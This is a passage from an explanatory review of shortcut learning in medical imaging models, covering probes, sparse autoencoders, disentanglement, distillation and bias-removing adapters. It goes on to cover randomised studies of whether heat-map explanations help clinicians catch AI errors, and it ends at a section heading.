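Here w · z multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher trains only w and b and leaves the network unchanged.

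Probes at several layers can show where a cue begins to affect a network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained networks to detect pneumothorax on nearly identical sets of chest X-rays. In some sets, an artificial cue, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square, matched the diagnosis perfectly. They then trained a disease probe at each layer and measured how far its outputs were from 0.5. The noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, while the squares did so mainly in later ones. To see this, they needed a second network trained without the cue, which a developer investigating an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

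A probe shows encoding, not reliance. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, come closer to measuring reliance. To build one for chest drains, a researcher trains a linear probe to separate images with drains from images without them, and takes the direction v in which the probe's output rises fastest. The sensitivity of the disease score S to that concept is

sensitivity = v · ∂S/∂z

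For each of many images, the researcher computes the rate at which the score changes when the network's internal values move slightly in the "drain" direction, then reports the share of images for which this rate is positive.

Suppose a network has two internal values, one for air around the lung and one for a drain, and its score is 2 × air + 0 × drain. A probe can easily detect the drain from these values. If the probe learns the direction v = (0, 1), the score's sensitivity along v is zero, which is correct because the network ignores drains. But patients with drains may also have more air around the lung than the comparison patients, so the probe may learn a direction such as (0.6, 0.8) instead. The sensitivity is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses drains. To avoid this error, the images with and without drains have to match in everything else.

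### Networks that have to name findings first

Developers can also build a readable stage into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part predicts findings that a doctor would recognise, such as a visible lung edge or an enlarged heart, and the second part predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. A doctor can correct a finding that looks wrong and get a new diagnosis. According to Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, changing these intermediate findings can suppress a model's reliance on a shortcut.

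The method usually requires training images labelled for every finding, which takes radiologists a lot of time. It also doesn't guarantee that the model recognises the findings properly. A developer might leave "chest drain" off the list of findings so that a pneumothorax detector can't use it. But if most of the training images that show a lung edge also show a drain, the first part of the model may use the drain to predict the lung edge. The diagnosis could then still depend on the drain, even though the model labels the finding "lung edge".

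If the developer trains the part that predicts findings together with the part that uses them to predict a diagnosis, the model can encode extra information in the exact probabilities. For example, it might give 0.93 for a lung edge with a drain and 0.91 for one without. Rounding each finding to "present" or "absent" would prevent that but would discard the model's uncertainty. The developer also has to test each finding for shortcuts, just as they would test a diagnosis.

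### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes, concept vectors and concept bottlenecks all need a list of properties to look for. A single internal value often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to use the simpler method of inspecting values one at a time. This happens because a network can represent more features than it has values, which researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal values as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one image. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use a standard version. The encoder turns the internal values x into features h, and the decoder rebuilds the internal values from them:

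h = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂h + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt values. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ.

An invented example shows how sparsity can make a network easier to interpret. Suppose the network has two internal values, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). To rebuild the values (1, 1), the decoder can use the first two features at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or the third alone at 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The single feature gives the lower loss. If an enlarged heart produces the values (1, 1), a researcher can then name one feature instead of interpreting two internal values that each mean several things.

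The same arithmetic can make shortcuts harder to find. Suppose (1, 0) represents a collapsed lung and (0, 1) a chest drain. If the two usually occur together, a merged feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. The autoencoder may therefore merge a shortcut with a disease where the two are most strongly linked.

### Sparse autoencoders on medical images

In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays and used the features to generate radiology reports. Renzulli and colleagues describe the diagnostic performance as competitive. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues say that a small number of features could represent clinically relevant concepts. They also note that the 2024 study covered only one type of image and one network design,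 and depended on text paired with the images to label the features.

Renzulli and colleagues used images from CheXpert to train their autoencoder on MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model that Pedersen and colleagues tested for its use of drains. The autoencoder expanded MedCLIP's 512 internal values into 8,192 features, about 30% of which were never active. On average, about 16 features were active per image, and these reproduced 98% of the variation in the internal values.

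To measure whether each feature stood for one finding, the team calculated how its correlations were spread over the diagnostic labels. The average entropy, which is lower when a feature correlates mainly with one label, was 2.25 bits, down from 2.38 for MedCLIP's own values. This is like going from an even spread over about 5.2 labels to one over about 4.8, so the typical feature was still far from having a single meaning.

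The team used MedGemma, a vision-language model, to name the features. MedGemma described what the X-rays that most strongly activated a feature had in common. The team then gave it the description and an equal mix of activating and non-activating images, and asked it to pick out the ones that matched. Guessing would score 50%, and the best feature scored 82%. MedGemma scored above 70% for 21 distinct descriptions of the autoencoder's features, compared with two for MedCLIP's own values. The count favours the autoencoder because it had 16 times as many features to choose from, but its overall distribution of scores was also somewhat better.

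Four of the 21 descriptions combine a disease with a medical device. One describes a "severe right-sided pneumothorax" with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". The autoencoder may have merged the disease with its treatment, or MedGemma may have mentioned tubes only because most of the example images showed them. A radiologist who saw the feature active on a new X-ray couldn't tell whether the lung or the tube had activated it.

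Wesp and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained autoencoders on two foundation models: BiomedParse, which is specialised for biomedical images, and DINOv3, which is not. As a control, they used BiomedParse with random weights. Their autoencoders kept only the strongest features, a fixed number on average, and set the rest to zero, rather than penalising active features.

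One test measured how well a few features could replace the full set of internal values in recognising anatomy. Ten features kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC of 0.907 and 82.4% of DINOv3's AUC of 0.912. These percentages look better than they are, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already about 55% of either model's score. Of the AUC above 0.5, ten features kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

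Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found useful features, because it is also possible with a network whose weights are random. The autoencoder reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in the random network's internal values, close to the 94.1% for the trained BiomedParse. But the features from the random network reached AUCs of only 0.606 to 0.651.

MedGemma also named the features in this study. For each model, the team took the 100 features whose example images had the most consistent anatomy. In a separate run, MedGemma ranked five descriptions for each feature and put the right one first for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so many of them may have been easy to reject. A description such as "CT of the abdomen" could be ranked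 first without being precise enough to reveal a shortcut. No doctors checked the names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started with a network trained to detect five heart and lung findings in MIMIC-CXR, because its features should matter more for diagnosis than those of a general-purpose model. They trained 100 networks similar to sparse autoencoders, which produced 1.5 million candidate features, and kept 5,000. They classed 400 of these as devices and 500 as artifacts. They then replaced the original classifier with a weighted sum of the features, so anyone can see how much each feature adds to a diagnosis.

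However, those weights describe the replacement, and the original network may use the features differently. The features may also partly reflect the radiologists' reports, because the input to the 100 networks combined each image with its report. The paper leaves naming the 5,000 patterns and having radiologists check them to future work, so the labels "device" and "artifact" are provisional.

In pathology, Witte and colleagues tested whether such features are useful for prediction. They cite earlier work, including a 2025 evaluation by Le, Shen and colleagues, as evidence that experts can recognise some sparse features across datasets. They note that choosing the relevant features often takes manual work, which their method, EXPOSE, automates.

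Researchers started with 8,141 pairs of matching prostate tissue images from two scanning set-ups. They trained an autoencoder with 3,840 features on a pathology model's embeddings, then trained a probe to tell the set-ups apart. They set the features with the probe's highest weights to zero and trained a classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

On the two familiar set-ups, the average AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.696 with 256 features switched off. Most of that gain came from the autoencoder, which reached 0.693 with every feature left on. On four versions of the tissue that the team prepared or scanned differently, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after the team switched off 3,500 of the 3,840 features. On one of the four, with thinner tissue sections, it fell from 0.605 to 0.586. The best number of features to switch off differed between familiar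 and unfamiliar images, so a new laboratory would need patients with known outcomes to choose it. The gains are small for a method that needs an extra network, and a linear classifier on the original embeddings did nearly as well.

### Has a sparse autoencoder found an unknown shortcut?

None of these four studies reports a new shortcut. Witte and colleagues gave their probe the set-up each image came from, so they could only find features linked to a difference they already knew about. Wesp and colleagues used scans without disease, so they could not find a cue that stands in for disease. The device features in *MedSAE* point to a link that radiologists had described years earlier. The 500 artifact patterns in *CXR-LanIC* are the most promising place to look for a new shortcut, but the paper doesn't report that any of them is one.

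A study of melanoma detectors is the best candidate for a case where reading a network's features revealed an unknown bias. Renzulli and colleagues say the study used sparse autoencoders to debug the networks and uncovered biases in the dataset. Their one-sentence summary doesn't specify the biases, which may be among those dermatologists already knew about, such as ink and scale bars. Witte and colleagues describe ProtoMIL, a pathology method in which experts identify features that respond to ink or staining artifacts and switch them off. The experts can recognise an artifact without having listed it beforehand, so they could find one they didn't expect.

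To show that a feature is a shortcut, a researcher would have to switch it off in the original network, count the diagnoses that change, and compare that count with the count from switching off random features of similar strength. Editing the suspected cue in the image itself would also help, because that test doesn't depend on having labeled the feature correctly.

### Keeping the disease and the cue apart

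Once developers know about a cue, they can retrain the network to separate it from the disease. This is called feature disentanglement. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, each network compressed an image into four numbers. Two of them, z₁, had to predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, had to predict the cue. Training minimised

loss = classification error + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how much the two pairs of numbers depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation. It checks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and is zero only if the two are independent. Another is mutual information, which a further network estimates during training. The benchmark also included a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, and adversarial training, the method described earlier for hiding a patient's group from a second network.

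All of these methods require labels showing whether the cue is present in each training image. With those labels, showing the network the rare combinations of disease and cue more often is a simpler option. Müller and Berens tested this rebalancing alone and together with the other methods.

They used three datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays from CheXpert, and cross-sectional scans of the retina. For the X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, either a man had fluid or a woman had none. One test set had no link between sex and disease, and another reversed the training pattern. The last column of the table shows how often a separate classifier could identify the patient's sex from z₁, where 50% is chance.

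| Training method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
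| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

Rebalancing alone did about as well as the best disentanglement methods on these X-rays. It left much more information about sex in z₁, so it would have looked only partly successful if judged by the probe alone, but its predictions relied on sex hardly more than those of the other methods.

Disentanglement helped more on the retinal scans. The task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the misleading cue was an artificial filter that imitated noise from image acquisition. When the link between the filter and drusen was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing alone, and 0.98 with rebalancing and distance correlation. The result with rebalancing alone varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.09), so the size of the advantage from adding distance correlation is uncertain.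 Mutual information reached 0.97 but took 76 minutes to train, compared with 10 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

The benefit also depended on how strongly the cue was linked to the target label. For the digits and the retinal scans, the methods helped little until roughly 90% of the training images with the cue also had the target label. For the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

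Distance correlation probably failed without rebalancing because the disease and the cue were so closely linked in the training data. A perfect fluid detector would also have predicted the patient's sex correctly 95% of the time, so a penalty on any dependence between the two would have penalised correct diagnoses. Rebalancing removes that conflict, but this doesn't explain why mutual information worked without rebalancing.

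### Copying a teacher that never saw the cue

Boland and colleagues tried to avoid labelling the cue in every image. They set aside 20% of the training images, without the artificial cue, and trained a "specialist teacher" on them. A second network, the student, then learned from the other 80%, which contained the cue. At several layers, probes on both networks predicted the disease, and training penalised the student for differing from the teacher:

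loss = cross-entropy + Σ D(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

The sum runs over the chosen layers and the final output, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the teacher gives a disease a probability of 0.70, a student that gives 0.75 gets a penalty of 0.006, and one that gives 0.99 gets 0.309. The penalty discourages the overconfidence that an easy cue produces.

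The table shows the gaps in sensitivity for pneumothorax in CheXpert between cases where the cue and the disease agreed and cases where they conflicted. In the student's training data, the cue matched the diagnosis perfectly.

| Cue | Ordinary training | Copying the final output only | Copying inner layers too | Trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.377 | 0.131 |
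| Square in a fixed place | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.079 | 0.020 |
| Square in varying places | 0.991 | 0.424 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

A gap of 1 means the network found every case with the cue and missed every case without it. Copying the inner layers removed most of the gap, but the noise still had a large effect. On X-rays from another hospital, which had no artificial cues, the students' AUCs were 0.733 to 0.763. The AUCs were 0.461 to 0.688 after ordinary training and 0.737 for the network trained without the cue.

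The method needs images free of the shortcut, so someone has to know what to exclude. In this experiment, "clean" seems to have meant free of the added noise and squares. CheXpert also contains images with real chest drains, the shortcut that Olesen and colleagues found. The teacher could have learned to use the drains and passed this on to the student, and comparing the student with a "clean" network wouldn't have revealed it. The experiment is good evidence that a student can avoid a cue absent from its teacher's training data, but it doesn't show that the student learned only signs of the disease.

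### Taking the hospital out of a finished model

Developers who use a large foundation model often can't retrain it. They can correct the colours of the images first, but *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* reports that two common stain corrections did not sufficiently reduce the resulting biases. It also found that the features of the models with the best published performance tended to predict most accurately which hospital an image came from, so developers can't solve the problem just by choosing the strongest model.

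Another option is to change the embedding. If a probe finds a direction u, of length 1, that separates two hospitals, a developer can project it out:

z′ = z − (z · u)u

Every embedding then has a value of zero in that direction, and the old probe can no longer distinguish the hospitals. With more than two hospitals, there are usually several directions to remove. A more complex classifier may still identify the hospital from the remaining values.

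Projection can also remove part of the disease signal. Suppose the removed direction u is (0, 1) and a tumour shifts the embedding by (0.8, 0.6). After projection, the shift is (0.8, 0), so the tumour's effect on the embedding is a fifth smaller. How much this matters depends on how much other patients vary along the remaining direction.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses adversarial training instead of projection. A small trainable network, the adapter, transforms the embeddings while the foundation model stays fixed. During training, the adapter receives a hospital classifier's error signal with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the hospital harder to identify. Zhang reports that this substantially suppressed the hospital signal and maintained or improved disease classification.

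*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports results for an adapter of this kind on breast cancer tissue. Without the adapter, a small classifier using embeddings from UNI, a pathology foundation model, could identify the hospital with an AUC of 0.95 and the disease with an AUC of 0.98. For Phikon-v2, the adapter lowered the hospital AUC from 0.99 to 0.76, while disease accuracy barely changed (0.87 and 0.86). An AUC of 0.76 is still well above chance, and the result varied widely, with a reported spread of 0.17.

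The network's features may still contain information about the hospital even when a classifier predicts it with a low AUC. The adapter is trained against one particular classifier, and a new one trained after the repair may predict the hospital better. The repair may also harm some patients even if average accuracy for the disease is stable, because accuracy could rise in one hospital and fall in another.

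### What a repair can remove by mistake

Some of the information that identifies a hospital may be medically useful. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, its slides will contain more aggressive tumours, and a network can identify the hospital partly by recognising them. An adapter that makes the hospital impossible to identify has to hide some of the difference in tumour aggressiveness.

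The pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues reported for Mount Sinai and the NIH (34.2% and 1.2%) show how large this effect could be. A perfect detector, which gave every pneumonia a 1 and everything else a 0, would identify the hospital with an AUC of

(1 + 0.342 − 0.012) / 2 = 0.665

without using any trace of the scanner or the markers. Forcing that AUC down to 0.5 would make the perfect detector worse. The developer should instead try to make the hospital unidentifiable among patients with the same diagnosis, or equalise the disease rates before training.

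Age and sex raise a similar question, because a doctor may have good reason to use them. Boland and colleagues point out that disentanglement methods often assume the cue they remove is completely irrelevant to the task, which may not be true. Whether to remove such a cue is partly a medical decision that can't be made from a probe's results alone.

Müller and Berens, who controlled one known cue at a time, also warn that correcting for one cue may lead a network to rely on another. This may have happened in the mammography study by Tsue and colleagues, where the scanner became easier to identify from the network's features after the team balanced the data by country.

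A repaired model is a new model and needs its own external test. Müller and Berens tested on images from the same collections they had trained on, and Witte and colleagues tested on altered versions of their own tissue samples. Boland and colleagues used outside data, but their outside set of skin images contained only 138 photographs. In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, 97 (30.1%) of 322 published comparisons of methods for adapting a foundation model included an external test of an adapted version. No family of methods was consistently better than the others.

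The external test also has to include enough patients who have only the cue or only the disease, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain.

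## Do explanations help doctors catch a model's errors?

Showing doctors a reason for each prediction might help them catch errors if a model that relies on a shortcut reaches the clinic, but in experiments that included wrong predictions, these explanations have usually given doctors little or no protection. Some studies found that explanations raised overall accuracy, but that doesn't show that doctors caught more of the model's mistakes.

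### Auditing a model and judging one patient

A developer who audits a model before release can compare hundreds of explanations, look for recurring patterns, and test a suspicion by editing the images. A doctor must decide whether the prediction for one patient is right, with one explanation and perhaps a few minutes to consider it. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* calls debugging and sanity checking the most defensible role for explanations. For example, a developer might discover that a model responds to scanner watermarks.

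The doctor's task is harder than the developer's because the doctor judges one prediction at a time. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients. Its heat map looks odd for 30 of those 50 and for 190 of the other 950. A developer who collects the 220 odd maps might notice that many of them mark the same corner of the image. A doctor who sees one odd map learns only that the prediction has a 14% chance of being wrong (30 in 220). Overruling the model whenever the map looked odd would correct 30 errors, create 190, and miss the 20 errors whose maps look normal.

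Doctors can also take part in audits. *MEDebiaser* (2025) describes a tool that lets them inspect a model's maps and correct its biases. Doctors who tried it said they could quickly find images with wrong predictions, and one called the explanations for those images "obviously off". These are the users' impressions, not a count of the errors they found.

### A model that used age to predict pneumonia

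The most direct test of bedside use is the randomised study of 457 clinicians mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The study recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the lungs and airways) was a cause.

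Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with all six predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The team had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps marked the collar bones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones is a sign of age.

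| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The study can't exclude a useful effect, since 7.2 points would be almost two thirds of the loss, though even that would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

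Poor heat maps probably don't explain the result. Technical tests have found many maps unreliable, but this one visibly marked the wrong part of the body, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch the error, they had to know what the colours meant, recognise that bones can reveal age, and conclude that the prediction had little to do with the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, the lead author, told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Few participants are likely to have had a radiologist's training, so radiologists might have done better.

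An auditor would have had an easier task with the same maps. Comparing the maps of a hundred patients would have shown that the model repeatedly marked bones, and checking the maps against the patients' ages would have confirmed the reason.

### When a model makes ordinary errors

In most other experiments, the model makes some mistakes but has no planted shortcut. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to decide whether the tumour on each of 25 MRI scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a colour map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. The team had compared 16 ways of making such maps and chosen the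 one that reflected the model's decisions most faithfully.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction (p = 0.002) and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The increase from adding the map was not significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, about the same as the neurosurgeons with both aids.

After seeing the map, the neurosurgeons changed 13 of 759 decisions, and four of those changes (31%) were wrong. Of the 44 changes they made after seeing only the prediction, eight (18%) were wrong. Thirteen changes are too few to estimate the first rate reliably, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 58%.

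Sorting the study's decision counts by whether the AI was right gives a clearer answer about errors.

| What the neurosurgeons had seen | Correct when the AI was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| Scan and prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| Scan, prediction and map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The wrong predictions led neurosurgeons to abandon eight correct answers. The maps then led them to correct three errors and make two new ones, a net gain of one correct answer. The study may understate how much maps can help, because the neurosurgeons had already answered twice before seeing one and may have been reluctant to change their answers again.

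In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by showing the prediction and the explanation together. They randomly assigned 31 medical geneticists to receive predictions alone or predictions with heat maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The geneticists looked at 18 photographs of children's faces and chose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected", first without the AI's help and then with it. The team picked the photographs so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

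When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with predictions alone and by 20.5 points with explanations. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 19.0 points with predictions alone and by 14.6 points with explanations, a difference that was not significant. The explanations may have affected their confidence more than their answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, average confidence after wrong predictions fell by 0.15 points in the group with explanations and by 0.06 in the other group. After right predictions, it rose by 0.41 with explanations and by 0.30 without. This pattern would be useful if larger studies confirmed it, because a doctor who feels less sure may ask a colleague, but the evidence is weak because the explanation group had only 13 people.

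In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, radiologists often opened the heat map, in many cases before they looked at the AI's suggestion. This suggests that doctors do not simply ignore explanations. They still had a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis when the suggestion was wrong, and error rates did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

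Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when the software withheld its wrong predictions and 55% of the time when it showed them, but the difference was not significant. Withholding predictions increased false negatives.

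### Studies in which explanations raised accuracy

The better results come mostly from explanations designed for a particular medical task. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features it has found in a skin lesion and marks where they are. Dermatologists had explained the training images in the same way. The team wanted to remove the guesswork that a plain heat map leaves.

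AI predictions raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanations brought no significant further gain, but it significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Without a gain in accuracy, higher confidence isn't necessarily an improvement, because some doctors will become surer of their mistakes unless confidence rises only when the diagnosis is correct.

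*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same research group, found that dermatologists were more accurate with explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles while a camera tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain of 2.8 points is about half an image per dermatologist.

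All the dermatologists saw the images first with predictions alone and then with explanations, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images a second time. A comparison group that saw the predictions alone both times would have separated the two effects. The average also doesn't show whether dermatologists rejected more of the AI's errors. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test, so if it did about as well on these 16 images, the dermatologists could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

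*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides stronger evidence. It compared radiologists who saw only the AI's predictions with a separate group who also saw explanations, as they examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy averaged 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them, an estimated improvement of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

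Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from healthy patients. If that detection rate is the sensitivity, specificity rose from about 68% to 77%. The explanations helped radiologists avoid false alarms but not find more lesions, probably because only a positive result gives the radiologist a spot to check.

### Does the kind of explanation matter?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven of them used attribution methods such as heat maps. The table gives the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

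| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians trusted the AI more or felt more confident | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Diagnoses or other decisions improved | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Only the studies in the last row tested whether explanations help doctors catch a model's errors, and that row has the fewest studies and the worst results. In one of the six, researchers chose cases that the AI had got wrong, and clinicians followed it on 86% of them. The two successful studies went beyond a standard explanation. One deliberately made it harder for doctors to accept the AI's answer without thinking, and the other showed them contrasting explanations.

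The 68% figure for better decisions is probably too high. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came from the prediction and the map added no significant improvement, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the review. Other studies that compared doctors using explained AI with doctors using no AI would have the same problem.

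According to the review, several studies linked explanations based on medical concepts or examples (such as similar cases or counterfactual images) to better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Attribution maps more often improved only the clinicians' opinions. This fits the contrast between the 2025 melanoma study and the neurosurgeon study, but the comparison involves different doctors, diseases and models. In one of the example-based studies, accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.9%.

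Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk. The study they call the most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two attribution methods. Counterfactuals scored clearly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. Another of the eight studies gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model. More detail made the explanations harder to understand, left trust unchanged and made diagnoses less accurate.

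### What doctors say about explanations

Doctors often say they want explanations, especially when they disagree with a model. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that clinicians became frustrated when software contradicted them without an explanation. The neurosurgeons also asked for the map more often when the AI's answer differed from their first answer. But two thirds of them wanted it for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never wanted it.

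In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists asked for several kinds of explanation together, including heat maps and written reasoning. The senior radiologists named bias in the training data as a main concern. Their concern is justified, but the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that a heat map beside each prediction is a poor way to reveal such bias.

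Doctors' ratings of an explanation are also a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. The neurosurgeons rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map matched their own judgement. One map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7, although Jin and colleagues had doubts about the recorded diagnosis for the second scan.

The explanations didn't clearly affect the neurosurgeons' trust either. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after they saw the AI's test results but before they used it. After 25 scans with predictions and maps, average trust was 6.6, so they had apparently formed their opinion from the test results.

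Some clinicians doubt that they need explanations. One told interviewers that doctors themselves work "in a complete black box" and that nobody questions them.

### What these experiments leave untested

Reader studies contain far more AI errors than most clinics would tolerate. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used 50 knee X-rays, selected so that the AI would be wrong on 15 of them. The paper explains that a nearly perfect model would give doctors few chances to show proper scepticism, while a very poor one would lose their trust at once. This design is sensible for studying behaviour, but the results are hard to apply to a clinic. Doctors may examine explanations closely when they have just seen several errors, but stop looking at them after a thousand correct predictions in a row.

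Some studies can't test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, because they include no cases that the model got wrong. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* used five cases in its diagnostic test, and the model was right on all of them. Clinicians can still say whether they find the explanations in such a test convincing.

Most participants also work through a fixed set of cases online, without the interruptions, colleagues and consequences of real practice. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested AI with explanations on patients in real time. In that study, emergency doctors received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. They may have sensibly relied on their own examination of the patient, or they may have had little use for the software.

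The biggest gap is that none of the experiments described here tested whether an explanation helps a doctor catch a disease that a model missed because the cue it relies on was absent. Only the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues deliberately used models that relied on the wrong cue, and its published example is a false alarm in which the heat map marked that cue. A network that relies on chest drains makes the opposite error when it clears a patient with an untreated collapsed lung. The image contains no drain for a heat map to mark, so the doctor would see a reassuring score beside an unremarkable map.

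## Is understanding needed if a trial shows that patients benefit?

A randomised trial can show that patients do better with a model even if nobody knows how the model works. Some researchers conclude that hospitals should ask for trials and stop asking for explanations. A trial is the best evidence of benefit, but it covers one version of a model in one setting. Knowing what the model relies on helps to predict where the benefit might disappear, though it can't show that the model benefits patients.

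### The case against requiring explanations

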